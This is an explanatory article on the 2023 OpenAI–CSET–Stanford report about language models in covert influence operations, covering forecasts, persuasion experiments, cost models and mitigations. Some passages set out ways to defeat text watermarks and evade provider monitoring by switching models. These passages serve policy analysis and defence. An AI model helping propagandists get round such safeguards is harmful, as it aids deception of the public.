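# "Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations": the January 2023 report by OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory

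## How the report was made, 2021 to January 2023

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, is a report on how AI systems that write text might change covert propaganda, and on what companies, governments and others could do about it. Its six authors came from OpenAI, an AI company; Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group; and the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose researchers investigated manipulation on social media. They published it on January 11, 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. They were highly confident in their main conclusion, that propagandists would find language models useful, but unsure exactly how propagandists would use them. They saw no single remedy, and thought the partial ones would need AI developers, social media companies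 and governments to work together.

### Influence operations

Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The definition covers true and false messages from any sender, so an accurate story counts if a foreign ministry plants it through a fake local newspaper. The report calls anyone who runs such an operation a propagandist, whether a government, a party or a firm working for hire. Many propagandists target their own country's citizens. In 2020, for example, Facebook suspended fake personas with links to Brazilian lawmakers and to President Jair Bolsonaro and his sons. Some operations aim to distract people from a damaging story rather than to persuade them.

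The best-known example is Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA). Its staff posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and sent direct messages to people in both communities. In 2016 they used Facebook to organize a protest and a counter-protest outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston. Neither would have happened without them, so the effect is easy to trace in this case, though it usually isn't. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users in late 2017 that found no substantial effect on their political attitudes from interacting with IRA accounts.

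The Russian effort around the 2016 election relied on hundreds of people. Investigators have caught fake accounts through mistakes people make when writing in a foreign language, such as a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where a native speaker would type an apostrophe. Goldstein and colleagues list three limits on influence operations: resources, the quality of the content, and the ease of detection. A machine that writes fluent text cheaply affects all three.

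### Language models, and who controls them

A language model is an AI system that can produce new text after being trained on large amounts of existing text. During training, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next word in a document, and a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that CSET researchers described the result as "autocomplete on steroids". Because the early models continued whatever text they were given, getting useful text out of them took practice. Given the question "What is 15 times 37?", a model might answer 555, or it might continue with "What is 89 times 5?", as though it were writing a school exam.

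Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small amount of data for a particular task. Building a leading model from scratch in 2022 cost tens of millions of dollars, though prices were falling quickly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had cost millions to train, and by September 2022 the company MosaicML could train a model of similar quality for under $500,000. Fine-tuning somebody else's model was far cheaper than either. Goldstein and colleagues thought it was beyond most individuals but within reach of any nation-state and of many firms and wealthy people.

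A propagandist still needs a model to use or fine-tune, and developers offered them on different terms. With access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another, the user sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The model stays on those servers, so the developer can monitor how people use it and cut them off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which Goldstein and colleagues call a "public" model. After release, the developer can no longer see who uses it or for what.

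When OpenAI (2020) opened GPT-3 to a limited group in June 2020, it provided access through an API. It gave three reasons for not releasing the model itself: selling access would pay for research, smaller businesses could not have run so large a model, and OpenAI could respond to misuse, which it could not do once others had the model. Disinformation had been a main worry with the earlier GPT-2. For GPT-3, OpenAI promised to end access for "astroturfing", the faking of grassroots support, and reviewed every application before it could go live.

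OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3, but by 2022 other developers had released large models openly. BigScience, a project of the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM for anyone to download in July 2022. At 175 billion parameters, it was as large as GPT-3. The Russian company Yandex had released a 100-billion-parameter model the month before. Meta gave copies of a 175-billion-parameter model to only some outside researchers, under a license that prohibited military and surveillance uses. The largest models, Google's PaLM and Megatron-Turing from Microsoft and Nvidia, were about three times the size of BLOOM and stayed private. Size is only a rough guide to ability, and some much smaller open models already matched GPT-3 on several tasks.

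### What GPT-3 could do for a propagandist

Researchers had begun testing GPT-3 on this kind of work within months of its release. A team at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's first academic partners, reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) that it could get the model to write polemics in the style of the Christchurch mosque shooter, imitate threads from a neo-Nazi forum, and answer questions as a committed believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory. The model also produced anti-Semitic text in Russian when given English prompts.

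CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, tested GPT-3 more fully. The researchers had free access to the model, which was not yet open to the public, and tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to do | What CSET found |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Write many different short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled, with little human involvement |
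| Elaboration | Turn a headline into a medium-length story that fits a given worldview | Did well; fine-tuning made results consistent |
| Manipulation | Rewrite a news article from a new perspective | Did reasonably well, in a small test |
| Seeding | Invent new narratives for a conspiracy theory | Easily mimicked QAnon's style; how followers would react was unclear |
| Wedging | Target particular groups with divisive messages | With a human partner, produced credible messages in minutes, some of them racist |
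| Persuasion | Change readers' views on a political issue | With a human partner, shifted answers in a survey |

The last row drew the most attention. Survey respondents read five short messages by GPT-3 about sanctions on China, and the share opposed to sanctions doubled. That is a striking effect for so little text, but it wasn't due to GPT-3 alone, because people had first discarded the weaker messages. The survey also put the messages in front of respondents, whereas people have to notice a propagandist's posts before the posts can change their minds.

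CSET's researchers concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the humans in a campaign, but would let them produce messages of moderate to high quality on a much larger scale. The model tended to lose focus and adopt extreme views, faults that matter less in disinformation than in most writing. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted their judgment that no existing system could replace "the entirety of the IRA". Some headlines were less restrained, and The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) rebutted them the same month. The complaint was fair with regard to "duping" humans. But the researchers also called their results a low-end estimate, reasoning that a government with more money and fewer scruples could do more with such a system than they had, and that argument is hard to dismiss.

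### The workshop and the year after it

By the middle of 2021 there was decent evidence that a language model could write material for influence operations, but little on how that would affect the operations as a whole, or on who could intervene and at what stage. OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory took up those questions together. The authors wrote a white paper and sent it to experts in machine learning, disinformation and policy. In October 2021 they brought 30 of those experts together for a two-day workshop on the threat and possible countermeasures. They continued working for more than a year after that, and many of the participants commented on a draft.

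Josh Goldstein started the project as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and finished it at CSET. Katerina Sedova left CSET for the US government before publication. The other authors were Micah Musser of CSET, Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory, and Girish Sastry and Matthew Gentzel, whom the title page lists under OpenAI.

The title page also names 23 workshop participants, without their affiliations. They include Andrew Lohn, listed as Drew Lohn, who had publicly presented CSET's GPT-3 findings, and Alex Newhouse, a co-author of the Middlebury study. The workshop provided ideas and criticism, but Goldstein and colleagues state that the report does not represent a consensus of the participants and that its mistakes are the authors' own.

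### OpenAI's part

Only two of the report's six authors worked for OpenAI. Sastry was a researcher employed on its Policy Research team who, according to CSET, worked on the security, misuse and evaluation of AI systems. Gentzel was a contractor and had moved to Longview Philanthropy by the time the report was published. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023), published the same day as the report, was therefore only partly right to call the warning eye-catching because it came "from OpenAI itself".

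The company's involvement went beyond those two. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, written by eight OpenAI staff and published in March 2022, said that the company had "co-organized" the workshop and that a publication would follow. Two of the eight, Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, took part in the workshop. Three more, Tyna Eloundou, Gretchen Krueger and Pamela Mishkin, gave feedback on a draft of the report. When the report came out, OpenAI put a summary on its website, including the warning that propagandists denied access to controlled models would probably turn to open-source ones. This involvement does not make the report company policy, and since the report endorses none of the countermeasures it discusses, OpenAI had no recommendations to adopt or refuse.

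On November 18, 2021, a month after the workshop, OpenAI removed the waiting list for GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2021). In the same announcement, it listed content that users could not generate, including disinformation, bulk spam, and anything meant to influence the political process or serve a campaign. These rules covered open as well as covert electioneering.

The people enforcing these rules found something they had not expected. They had built their guidelines and detection systems with misleading political content in mind. By March 2022, OpenAI reported, they had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than influence operations. The examples they gave were spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. They published no breakdown, so the number of propagandists among those hundreds is unknown. It may have been very small.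 It is also possible that a careful propagandist was harder to spot than a spammer, and a count of those caught cannot settle which. (The company published an account of five covert operations in May 2024, in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024).)

OpenAI's staff also changed their minds about text length. In past operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI had capped how much text GPT-3 would return at once. A pilot study showed that the caps made little difference to rule-breaking, and the staff came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were more dangerous. This fits CSET's finding a year earlier that writing short, varied messages was the one task at which GPT-3 excelled with almost no help.

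While OpenAI's researchers were helping to write about restricting access to language models, the company was making access to its own easier. According to the change log in its *Usage policies*, from October 25, 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval of their applications, and from November 9 they no longer had to register them. OpenAI would instead rely more on automated and manual monitoring to catch abuse afterwards. Goldstein and colleagues note that a faster, more automated sign-up had replaced the old vetting of users' purposes.

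### Stated biases and limits of scope

The authors write that their backgrounds may bias them, because several of them work directly for AI developers and because they do not represent many of the communities that influence operations may affect. They ask other researchers to survey the people most at risk. OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, so an argument that open release is dangerous would suit it commercially. The report does not read as if it were written to make that argument, however. The authors warn that tighter access rules would concentrate power in a few companies, and they doubt that such rules would work while good open-weight models exist. It is harder to rule out that their backgrounds influenced which questions they thought worth asking.

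The report covers text but not images, audio or video, although a crude fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender had circulated in March 2022. It gives three reasons for this choice: disinformation researchers had studied text less than images and video, machine-written text seemed especially hard to recognize, and access to text models was spreading fast. It also leaves out censorship and other forms of information control.

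Goldstein and colleagues use Russia and Iran as examples but do not assess any particular actor. They describe tactics that could appear in many settings and do not estimate how likely a given government is to adopt them. This makes the work harder to test, because any operation that uses a language model supports the general claim, while a government's decision not to use one doesn't contradict it. They call the exercise "inherently speculative" and describe their projections about the technology as plausible futures, not explicit forecasts.

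The technology was also changing as they wrote. Their list of leading models dates from September 2022. They wrote that no free online tool in 2022 could generate state-of-the-art text at scale, and they named whether easy-to-use tools would arrive as one of the critical unknowns. By the time the report appeared, anyone with a web browser could try ChatGPT.

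## What the report forecast about actors, behaviors and content

Goldstein and colleagues organized their forecasts with the ABC framework, which the disinformation researcher Camille François proposed in 2019. It divides a disinformation campaign into actors (who is behind it), behaviors (the techniques they use) and content (what they put out). Investigators look at all three because a campaign can be deceptive in only one of them, as when real activists use automated accounts to look more numerous.

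The report makes seven forecasts. One depends on "copypasta", identical or near-identical text posted by many accounts, which has often exposed influence operations.

| Part | Forecast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Cheaper text puts operations within more people's reach |
| Actors | Hired firms become more important | Firms that automate their writing gain an edge |
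| Behaviors | Campaigns get larger | The supply of writers no longer limits volume |
| Behaviors | Existing tactics get cheaper | For example, trying out messages on one platform before using them on others |
| Behaviors | New tactics appear | Models can write in real time, as in one-to-one chatbots |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | Models make up for a writer's weak grasp of the audience's language or culture |
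| Content | Operations become harder to discover | Each post can have its own wording, so copypasta disappears |

### Actors and behaviors

Two people who weren't propagandists provided the evidence that newcomers could run such campaigns. In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned an open-weight model on posts from the message board 4chan, named it GPT-4chan, and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there in three days. In October 2019, when Idaho asked for public comments on changes to its Medicaid health program, a Harvard Medical School student submitted comments written by GPT-2 as though they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers could not tell them from comments written by people. Goldstein and colleagues argue that if one student could do this, political actors could too. The cases are convincing evidence that newcomers could run such campaigns but weaker evidence that many would, because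 neither shows that the cost of writing had kept others out.

The forecast about hired firms starts from a trend unrelated to AI. Political actors were already outsourcing influence operations, sometimes to companies that also did ordinary marketing. Such a company has legitimate reasons to want a language model, so an AI developer would probably grant it access.

Goldstein and colleagues cite a field experiment in which researchers sent over 30,000 emails to 7,132 state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, and on others there was no detectable difference. Repeated, falsified comments had already swamped a US consultation on internet regulation in 2017, without AI. The repetition made those comments easy to recognize afterwards, but a language model can word each comment differently.

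*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is about as direct a test of the forecast as an outsider could run. It measured the change in output at DC Weekly, a fake American news site in a Russian-linked network. Until September 2023, the site's operators copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. Then they began rewriting them with an OpenAI model, which they revealed by accidentally publishing some of the model's notes. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the range of topics widened. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. Other changes at the site around the same time may explain part of the increase in output.

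Goldstein and colleagues suggested two new tactics. A website could show each visitor an article written for that person's age, sex and politics, which no human staff could manage. Or a propagandist could use chatbots to argue with people one at a time. The second tactic was speculative in 2022, when, according to the report, models offered little interactivity or sustained dialogue. The evidence for it was an experiment in which an older kind of chatbot had affected people's intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine.

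### What a post costs

The forecasts about actors and scale both depend on language models saving propagandists money, and Goldstein and colleagues give a short argument that they do. Suppose a propagandist pays workers w dollars an hour and each writes L_h posts an hour, so a post costs w / L_h. With a language model, each worker instead reviews L_r drafts an hour, so a draft costs w / L_r to review, plus a small amount c to generate. If a share p of the drafts is usable, a worker must review 1/p drafts on average to find a usable one, so each usable post costs (w / L_r + c) / p.

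For someone using an existing model over a long campaign, c is tiny compared with wages. Leaving it out, the model is cheaper when w / (p × L_r) is less than w / L_h, which simplifies to:

L_r / L_h > 1 / p

If a worker earns $10 an hour and can either write 10 posts or review 100 model-written drafts in that time, each post written by hand costs $1.00 and each review costs $0.10. If only a quarter of the drafts are usable, the worker reviews four on average to get one usable post, for $0.40. In this example, the model would save money as long as more than one draft in ten was usable. That threshold doesn't depend on the wage, so lower pay reduces the savings but doesn't change whether there are any.

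*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), published that August by Micah Musser, one of the report's authors, put figures to this argument. Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to estimate that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. On average, a human-written post cost about $0.44. There were no data on how quickly propagandists review drafts, so Musser assumed, based on studies of programmers using AI, that reviewing was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing. Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from these ranges and found a break-even point of p = 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.51. Nearly all of that uncertainty came from the reviewing speed.

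With a model that produced usable text 75% of the time, a propagandist would save about $3 million over 10 million tweets, or roughly two-thirds of the writing costs, though the estimate ranges from $430,000 to $9.4 million. This is a modest sum for a state. Twitter's public releases, which are certainly an undercount, attribute about 5 million tweets to Russian operations between 2018 and 2021. At Musser's average, a model would have saved those operations around $1.5 million over three years, while the Internet Research Agency's budget for 2014 alone was reportedly $10 million.

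Writing may not be the main expense anyway. As Musser points out, keeping a large network of fake accounts alive can cost more than filling it with text, and a language model does little about that. Nor does everyone want to save money. A government department whose standing depends on its headcount may prefer to keep its writers. Private firms have a stronger incentive to automate, and governments paid them at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. This supports the forecast about hired firms better than anything in the 2023 report itself. (Musser also calculated how far monitoring by AI companies would deter propagandists, which bears on the mitigations.)

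### Whether the content persuades and escapes notice

Goldstein and colleagues thought that models could already write short posts as well as people. They printed the most retweeted post from a Russian-backed operation run from Ghana, about police using a taser on a man holding his baby, next to a model's imitation that is at least as fluent.

Propagandists often want reputable outlets to republish their claims, a practice known as narrative laundering, so they need longer articles that pass as real journalism. Russian military intelligence ran a site called the Inside Syria Media Center, with invented reporters whose work other publications accepted. The operation was exposed after an editor noticed that the reporters were plagiarizing one another. The Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers for its front outlets, and some of them looked into who was paying them. A model that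 writes an original article in seconds removes the need for plagiarism and hired freelancers, both of which risk exposure.

The report cited a working paper as evidence that such articles could persuade people. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues have since published it as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from Russian or Iranian covert campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In a December 2021 survey, they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall with Mexico.

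| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with better prompts and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates the model's performance because the researchers used the survey's own results to identify the "best" articles. Some of those articles may have scored highest by luck, and a propagandist would have to guess or run tests to find them. The comparison in the middle of the table, in which a model from 2020 with light supervision roughly matched the professionals, is more reliable. But the professionals weren't very good, since only 38.7% of respondents found the original propaganda trustworthy.

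Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the forecast about copypasta in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They collected repeated posts from two real campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US election was stolen and the other promoting a COVID-19 conspiracy film. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the posts, which made the vocabulary 44% more varied while mostly keeping the meaning. Leading detectors of AI text failed to recognize the results. This supports only part of the report's prediction, because platforms can also find networks by how the accounts behave, which paraphrasing doesn't hide. The persuasive benefit was slight. Among 1,200 participants, those who saw the paraphrased posts thought the false story was more widely believed than those who saw unrelated posts did, but on most measures the paraphrased posts did no better than the copypasta.

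### Persuasion by conversation

The chatbot forecast, the most speculative of the seven, has since received the strongest experimental support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 did so 52% more.

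Tailoring, the other new tactic, had much less effect. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of tailoring added as much as one point. Telling the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence worked far better but made its claims less accurate, which is unlikely to deter a propagandist. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% under others.

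Conversation can also affect how people feel about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations had larger effects than video advertisements usually do. According to Bailey and Torres in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025), about six minutes with a model favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters in the US experiment 3.9 points toward her.

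*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive people and models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were. Participants were not told which they were talking to. The models beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional fundraising canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research.

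The models' advantage came largely from writing more and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they did exactly as well as debaters who had been coached on how the AI argued. A propagandist posing as an ordinary citizen would have to give up most of this advantage, because instant essays would expose the persona as fake. The propagandist could still run as many copies of the model as they could pay for, each as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

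*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as opinions. Participants were asked to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, after a conversation of about seven minutes. Conversations with a persuasive model raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the model that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Influence operations often aim to mobilize sympathizers rather than convert opponents, as with the Houston protests of 2016.

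### What a paid survey cannot show

All of these participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid them to read or talk. Like CSET's survey on China sanctions, these experiments did not have to get anyone's attention or get past a platform's defenses. The median conversation in the contest with debaters lasted 14 minutes, a long time to argue about policy with a stranger online. Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Covert operators give no such warning, so the results could be too low as easily as too high.

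The effects also fade over time. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with participants from the contest with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This gives a propagandist reason to hold conversations shortly before a vote, or to talk with the same person many times, which none of these studies tested.

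An experiment of this kind can show that a message persuades people who receive it, but not how many people a campaign will reach, which may matter more for mass persuasion. Goldstein warned, in remarks quoted in ISPR's *Study* (2024), against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

### The critical unknowns and ChatGPT

How far the forecasts came true would depend on how fast models became easier to use, more reliable and cheaper to run. Goldstein and colleagues expected all three improvements but could not predict their pace. Models were still unreliable in 2022, when one trained before COVID-19 would invent answers about it. In the cost inequality, greater reliability raises p, which makes more tasks worth automating. Some operations could do without it, since a bot that only has to cause confusion can be incoherent.

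It was also unclear when easy-to-use tools would arrive. The report drew a comparison with fake profile pictures, which became common in influence operations once websites offered AI-generated faces at a click. Among possible future changes, it listed a state-of-the-art language model that anyone could use online for free through an easy interface. ChatGPT, which was already out when the report was published, came close to that description.

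Musser found early signs that convenience mattered more to operators than cost. By 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's stock refusals, apparently because nobody had checked the output. On Musser's figures, even fairly small campaigns would have saved money by fine-tuning an open-weight model instead.

The report also asked whether models would become persuasive as they grew, or whether propagandists would have to build that skill in. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments suggest some of both. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Using a second model to pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. People with modest computers could therefore run a strongly persuasive model, but the method is harder to copy than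 it sounds, because the researchers trained the second model on 56,283 conversations with people's opinions measured before and after.

A determined government might instead train its own model, but judging by Musser's figures, this would probably be a poor investment. Spending $4.6 million to train a better model, rather than $600 to fine-tune an existing one, would pay off only after about 410 million posts. By one estimate, the Chinese government posts 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write them, so no single office would recover the cost.

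The last unknown was whether norms would discourage propagandists from using language models. Goldstein and colleagues compared such a norm to the restraints on nuclear weapons, assassination and mercenaries, and suggested that states, AI researchers or the public relations industry might start one. Their precedent was an open letter in which AI researchers condemned GPT-4chan. In 2025, Dash and colleagues cited reports of propagandists using ChatGPT in Rwanda, Russia, China and Iran.

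## The fourteen mitigations and what became of them

A propagandist who wants to use a language model needs a model that writes convincingly, reliable access to it, a way to put its text in front of people, and an audience that the text can influence. Goldstein and colleagues sort countermeasures by which of these needs they target. Their four stages (model construction, model access, content dissemination and belief formation) follow the logic of a "kill chain", the series of steps an attacker must complete, any of which a defender can interrupt. Interrupting one step may achieve less than it seems to, because a propagandist can use somebody else's model, build one or steal one, and blocking one of these routes leaves the other two. Any propagandist can also go back to human writers.

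The authors apply four tests to each measure:

- Technical feasibility: whether anyone can build it, leaving politics aside.
- Social feasibility: whether the institutions involved could and would do it. It helps if one of them can act alone, has a reason to, and can do so under existing law.
- Downside risk: the harm it might do, such as censorship, or bias toward particular languages or views.
- Impact: how far it would reduce the threat from AI-assisted operations.

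Warning people about AI-written text is easy but achieves much less than removing all of it from the internet, which would solve the whole problem but which nobody can do. None of the report's fourteen measures passes all four tests, so it concludes that there is no "silver bullet". The report endorses none of the measures and leaves open whether companies should act voluntarily or under regulation.

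The table gives each measure's main promise and limitation, according to the report. Some of the evidence in the last column is as old as the report.

| Stage | Mitigation | Promise | Limitation | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | More detectable outputs | AI-written operations become easy to find | Technically hard; developers must coordinate | 2026: Anthropic watermarks text worldwide, OpenAI by default only in the EU |
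| Construction | More fact-sensitive models | Models spread falsehoods less effectively | Affects only some operations | 2025: GPT-4o became less accurate under instructions to persuade with facts |
| Construction | "Radioactive" data spread online | Future models' text is easier to detect | May not work for text; easy to evade | Models trained on watermarked text can carry a trace of it |
| Construction | Government limits on training data | Fewer new models where the law applies | Needs strong political will | 2026: White House opposes a new federal AI regulator |
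| Construction | Government controls on AI hardware | Prevents some future models | Could raise tensions and hurt legitimate firms | US chip controls on China since October 2022 |
| Access | Stricter usage restrictions | Propagandists struggle to use the best models | Providers must coordinate; legitimate users suffer | 2026: OpenAI still catches operations using ChatGPT |
| Access | New norms for releasing models | Limits access to future models | Can't recall models already released; concentrates power | Open-weight models remain available |
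| Access | Closing security holes | Prevents theft and tampering | Covers only one route to a model | 2023: some defenses were still research problems |
| Dissemination | Platforms and AI providers identify AI content together | Better odds of detecting operations | Misses encrypted channels and unwilling platforms | 2026: OpenAI's text detector is for approved researchers |
| Dissemination | "Proof of personhood" to post | Operations cost more | Determined operators can pass the tests | 2026: some US states have a weaker rule, that bots must identify themselves |
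| Dissemination | Safeguards for bodies that invite public comment | Protects them from AI-written campaigns | May discourage real participants | 2023: many US agencies did not check comments |
| Dissemination | Provenance standards | More AI content is detectable | Needs large-scale coordination | 2026: in use for images, little help with text |
| Belief | Media literacy campaigns | Operations have less effect | May lower trust in true content | 2024: OpenAI and Microsoft start a $2 million fund |
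| Belief | AI tools for consumers | People find better information | Bias and overreliance | 2026: OpenAI offers a public checker for images, audio and PDFs |

### Marking machine-written text

Radioactive data comes from work on images. Researchers at Meta imperceptibly altered training images and could then recognize the resulting model's output, even when only 1% of the images were altered. Goldstein and colleagues considered two versions for text. Developers could all agree to add such data to their own training sets, or a government or media company could post large amounts of it online, where developers would collect it unknowingly. One rich organization could carry out the second version alone, but it would be secretly altering the internet on a large scale, and developers might filter the data out. Neither version would affect existing models.

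Hiding a signal in text is difficult. Pixels can be altered slightly without anyone noticing, but a short post has few words to alter. The report also warns that a pattern clear enough to identify a single post might be clear enough for a propagandist to find and remove. According to the report, detection might work on large batches of text but would probably never work on individual posts.

Twenty days after the report appeared, OpenAI released a classifier meant to tell machine writing from human writing without any hidden signal. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the classifier correctly flagged 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If a model had written 100 out of 1,000 posts, the classifier would flag 26 of those and 81 of the 900 human ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI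 withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy.

A watermark is more promising because the developer adds the signal while the model writes. At each step, a model rates the possible next words and normally picks at random among the good ones. In the method Anthropic uses, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance.

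OpenAI had built a text watermark by August 2024 but withheld it. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI called the method highly accurate but "trivial" for bad actors to circumvent. They could translate the text, have another model reword it, or ask the model to insert a special character between words and then delete it. OpenAI also worried that the watermark could stigmatize non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write.

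Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required AI providers to make generated text detectable, except when it is very short, according to Information Age. That month, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced a watermark for all future Claude models. It would apply worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it by region. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Its API customers elsewhere can turn the watermark on, but propagandists have no reason to do so.

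In OpenAI's own tests, a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts detected 69.0% of marked texts in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian, though a stronger setting improved detection in the weaker languages. The EU's code of practice exempts outputs under 200 tokens (word pieces), or about 150 words of English. Musser assumed that a typical tweet is 40 tokens long, so single posts of that length are exempt. A propagandist who asked for 50 posts at once might get marked text, but investigators would have to regroup the posts to find the mark. This is close to what Goldstein and colleagues expected.

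Watermarks may also make the radioactive-data idea work by accident. A model trained on another model's watermarked text can inherit a detectable trace, so watermarked text that ends up online could leave one in later models. Whether the trace would survive among all the other text on the web is much less certain. Users of open-weight models can remove a watermark that the developer has added on top, and in 2023 Musser considered it an open question whether anyone could build one that survived fine-tuning. Brookings expected watermarks to be useful mainly for popular models and of limited use when the stakes are high.

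### Restricting access, and the dispute over it

Goldstein and colleagues list five of the many ways a company can restrict a model it offers through an API: asking users to declare their purpose, banning apps that pass strangers' text to the model, admitting only trusted institutions, limiting how much each user can generate, and blocking certain requests. All of them lose the company money or customers, and they work only if its competitors do the same, because otherwise propagandists go to the provider with the fewest restrictions. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 published joint guidelines in 2022, but it was too early to say how many others would adopt them.

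Even a company that monitors its users well may not deter propagandists. In Musser's cost model, monitoring adds one term to the price of a usable post. If the company detects a share λ of drafts, and each detection costs the propagandist P in time spent opening a new account, the price becomes:

(w / L_r + c + P × λ) / p

The propagandist will accept the added cost of monitoring until an alternative is cheaper. In the earlier example, reviewing a draft costs $0.10 and writing a post by hand costs $1.00. If 75% of a closed model's drafts are usable, each post costs about $0.13, so monitoring could add up to $0.87 before the propagandist went back to human writers. But if an open-weight model produces usable drafts 70% of the time, at about $0.14 a post, monitoring can add only about a cent before the propagandist switches to that model.

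Musser's estimates follow the same pattern. If there were no open-weight alternative, a company would have to detect about 4% of drafts to deter a propagandist completely (95% interval 0.9% to 12%). With an alternative 90% as good, perfect monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million tweets. Elsewhere the paper gives $740,000 for a slightly better alternative. Either sum is small for a state, though the higher one is hard to reconcile with the paper's own formula, which yields roughly $100,000 for average inputs.

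However, not every propagandist looks for the cheapest option, and Musser suggests that a refusal or a ban might discourage some from using language models at all. Others keep using monitored models. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, OpenAI disclosed in June 2026 a Chinese operation that had used ChatGPT to write posts on tariffs, AI policy and data centers.

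Open-weight models limit what monitoring can do, so the obvious next step is to stop releasing them, but this proposal draws the sharpest disagreement. AI researchers had traditionally shared their work. OpenAI broke with that custom by delaying the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 and later by keeping GPT-3 behind an API, and Goldstein and colleagues note that both decisions drew serious criticism. They accept much of the case against such limits, which is that withholding models concentrates power, slows useful research, and does nothing about models already released. They mention staged release and safety reviews before publication as possible norms but do not say which norms would be right.

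Other critics doubted that there was much of a threat to prevent. Musser's examples include Connor Leahy, who took part in the 2021 workshop, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Musser suggests two reasons for doubt: people still have to check what a model writes, and disinformation was already very cheap to produce. If the skeptics are right, withholding a model harms researchers and barely inconveniences propagandists. Musser estimated real but modest savings, which only partly answers the skeptics. But in September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress, urged the White House to address "unsafe releases" of image models that lacked content restrictions.

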